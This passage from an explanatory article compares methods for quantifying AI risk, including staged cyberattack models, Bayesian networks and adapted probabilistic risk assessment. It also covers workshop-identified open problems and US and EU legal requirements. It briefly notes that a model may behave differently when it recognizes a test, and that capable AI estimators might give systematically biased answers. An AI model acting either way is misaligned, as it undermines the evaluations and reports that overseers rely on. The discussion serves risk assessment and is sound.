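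SaferAI's researchers also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to multiply their factors together. Jackson and colleagues include defences as separate variables. In their example network, whether an employee opens a deceptive email depends on both the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filter. The example illustrates the structure and does not calculate a real risk.

A realistic network would require many estimates. A variable with five causes, each with three possible states, needs estimates for all 3^5 = 243 combinations of those states. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders adapting to each other. A network also cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call that a question for society, and point out that the people exposed to cyberattacks are usually not the people who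 control the technology.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the methods of reactor engineers. Those methods require a list of parts that can fail, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Assessors using the adapted method therefore examine a system's abilities, its knowledge and the tools it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm.

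Each risk is placed in a broad band of likelihood, such as a factor of ten, because there are no records from which to calculate a precise figure. Murray and colleagues describe the suggested calculation as multiplying three probabilities: that the ability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 5%, 2% and 10%, the result is one in 10,000. If each value is three times too low, the true figure is 27 times higher, or about one in 370. Broad bands reflect this uncertainty better than precise figures, but a band that covers only a factor of ten would still exclude the true figure here.

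| | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues | Wisakanto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How much yearly damage does AI add? | Has the risk crossed a threshold? | Which risks does a system pose, and roughly how large are they? |
| Starting point | Attacks divided into stages | A network of abilities, attackers and defences | A survey of the system's abilities, knowledge and tools |
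| Form of the answer | A range in dollars | A probability | Bands of likelihood and severity |
| Produced so far | Nine cyber models | An illustrative network | A workbook for assessors |

### Problems that nobody has solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and researchers behind all three approaches contributed to it. One problem it describes is that the inputs to these models tend to rise and fall together. An AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others, yet most current models treat the stages as independent.

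In the invented example, suppose AI raises the success rate of each stage to either 50% or 70%, with equal probability. If the stages are independent, the chance that all four rates are 70%, which would mean 36 successful attacks a year, is one in 16. If the rates are always the same across stages, that chance is one in two, and the expected number of successful attacks a year rises from 19 to 23. Estimating how factors depend on each other is laborious, since ten factors form 45 pairs. SaferAI's simulation captures some of this dependence by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so that an optimist's estimates stay together.

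Data are scarce in every category. Benchmarks stop being useful once AI systems solve nearly everything in them, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Incident databases rarely record whether AI contributed to an attack. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it, so the baseline will depend on increasingly old records or experiments.

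Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the workshop paper suggests treating many current estimates as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger deserves attention, but a regulator needs an upper bound to judge whether a system is safe. The cyber models have a related gap because they estimate average damage without modeling rare, enormous attacks separately. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, which overstates the danger if a company's safeguards work, and omit how defenders would respond.

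It is difficult to check a risk model against events when the catastrophes it describes have never happened. Researchers can test parts of it, for example by giving a hacking task to two groups of novices, only one of which has AI, and comparing the difference in their success with the experts' estimate. They can also build several models on different assumptions. Two models might produce different estimates of annual damage but still show that the same safeguard would prevent the most, which may be enough for choosing safeguards.

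AI estimators would make it affordable to build many risk models, but the approach would be circular because it would use AI systems to assess the danger of AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems might give systematically biased answers, and recommend combining AI estimates with human oversight.

Someone also has to keep the risk models up to date, because a much stronger AI system can appear within months. Workshop participants thought such a release, or a new kind of attack, should trigger a revision even if none is scheduled. Some wanted developers to build the first version and outside evaluators to challenge it. They also wanted to bar organizations from auditing risk models they had helped to build, to avoid a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's.

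Participants looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independent models, as an example of how to combine the results. They also noted that governments can press the panel to play down its findings, and that AI companies would have strong reasons to do the same. They pointed to NASA's confidential aviation reporting system as an example of how to collect incident reports. NASA runs the system because airlines hesitated to report directly to their regulator. AI developers might also need legal protection before they disclosed a danger they had not yet fixed.

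### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how companies that sign it can meet them. According to the workshop paper, signatories must both model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods. The code does not define the state of the art, and according to the paper, there is no consensus on what it is.

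California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarize its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, though the statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

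This definition fits the cyber models poorly. Two thousand attacks costing $1 million each would cause $2 billion of damage in a year, though no single attack would reach the limit. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion attack has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but it is the kind of risk the law addresses. A company that reported expected annual damage could therefore rank the two in the wrong order for the purposes of SB 53. The definition also sets a minimum harm but no minimum probability, so companies still have to judge how unlikely an event must be before they can leave it out.

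New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose plans for preventing severe harms, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and automated crime. They must also report critical safety incidents. These reports could eventually help with the shortage of data, as reports of mishaps did for nuclear power.

Dario Amodei's November 2026 principles for legislation go further. They would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier developers and give the government power to block risky training. Under a disclosure law, a weak risk estimate mainly misinforms the public, but if officials can stop training runs based on such estimates, it could lead them to halt a harmless project or let a dangerous one continue. Officials would also need an agreed threshold, which Jackson and colleagues are trying to make measurable.

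### Whether the numbers do more harm than good

Sceptics can point to earlier attempts to estimate the risk of rare disasters. The Reactor Safety Study's error bars were too narrow, and two estimates of the risk from one kind of virus laboratory differed by a factor of 40 million. A precise figure can give decision-makers more confidence than the evidence supports. Some workshop participants worried that complex models of AI risk could do this, because extra detail can hide how little anyone knows about the inputs.

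A company that wanted a low estimate could also get one in many ways, such as dividing the attack into more stages. In the invented example, four stages at 60% each give attackers a 13% chance of success. With eight stages at 60% each, the chance drops below 2%. The smaller stages ought to be easier, at about 77% each, but experts judging them one at a time may not raise their estimates enough. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger, that a detailed list of stages inevitably misses some routes that an expert might have allowed for when judging the attack as a whole.

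Proponents of numerical risk estimates reply that verbal assessments are harder to correct. If a company writes that a model provides no "significant" help to attackers, no later evidence can clearly prove it wrong. Numbers let critics find the exact stage where they disagree. The nine human experts in the cyber study differed much more about quantities, such as how many people would attack, than about chances of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, but it also suggests that better data on those quantities would help.

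Defenders of quantification also cite aviation, where American rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But engineers can test aircraft parts and have long records of how they fail, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The defenders' argument is therefore convincing when risk estimates are used to choose defences and decide what to study next, but much less so when they are used to declare a model safe to release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission made much the same distinction about the reactor study's figures in 1979.

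Some of the predictions can be tested before any catastrophe. One of SaferAI's models implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks of a common type once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If it does not appear, the researchers will have good reason to revise the model. If it does, they will still have to work out how much of it AI caused, because AI systems and the pattern of attacks will both have been changing.
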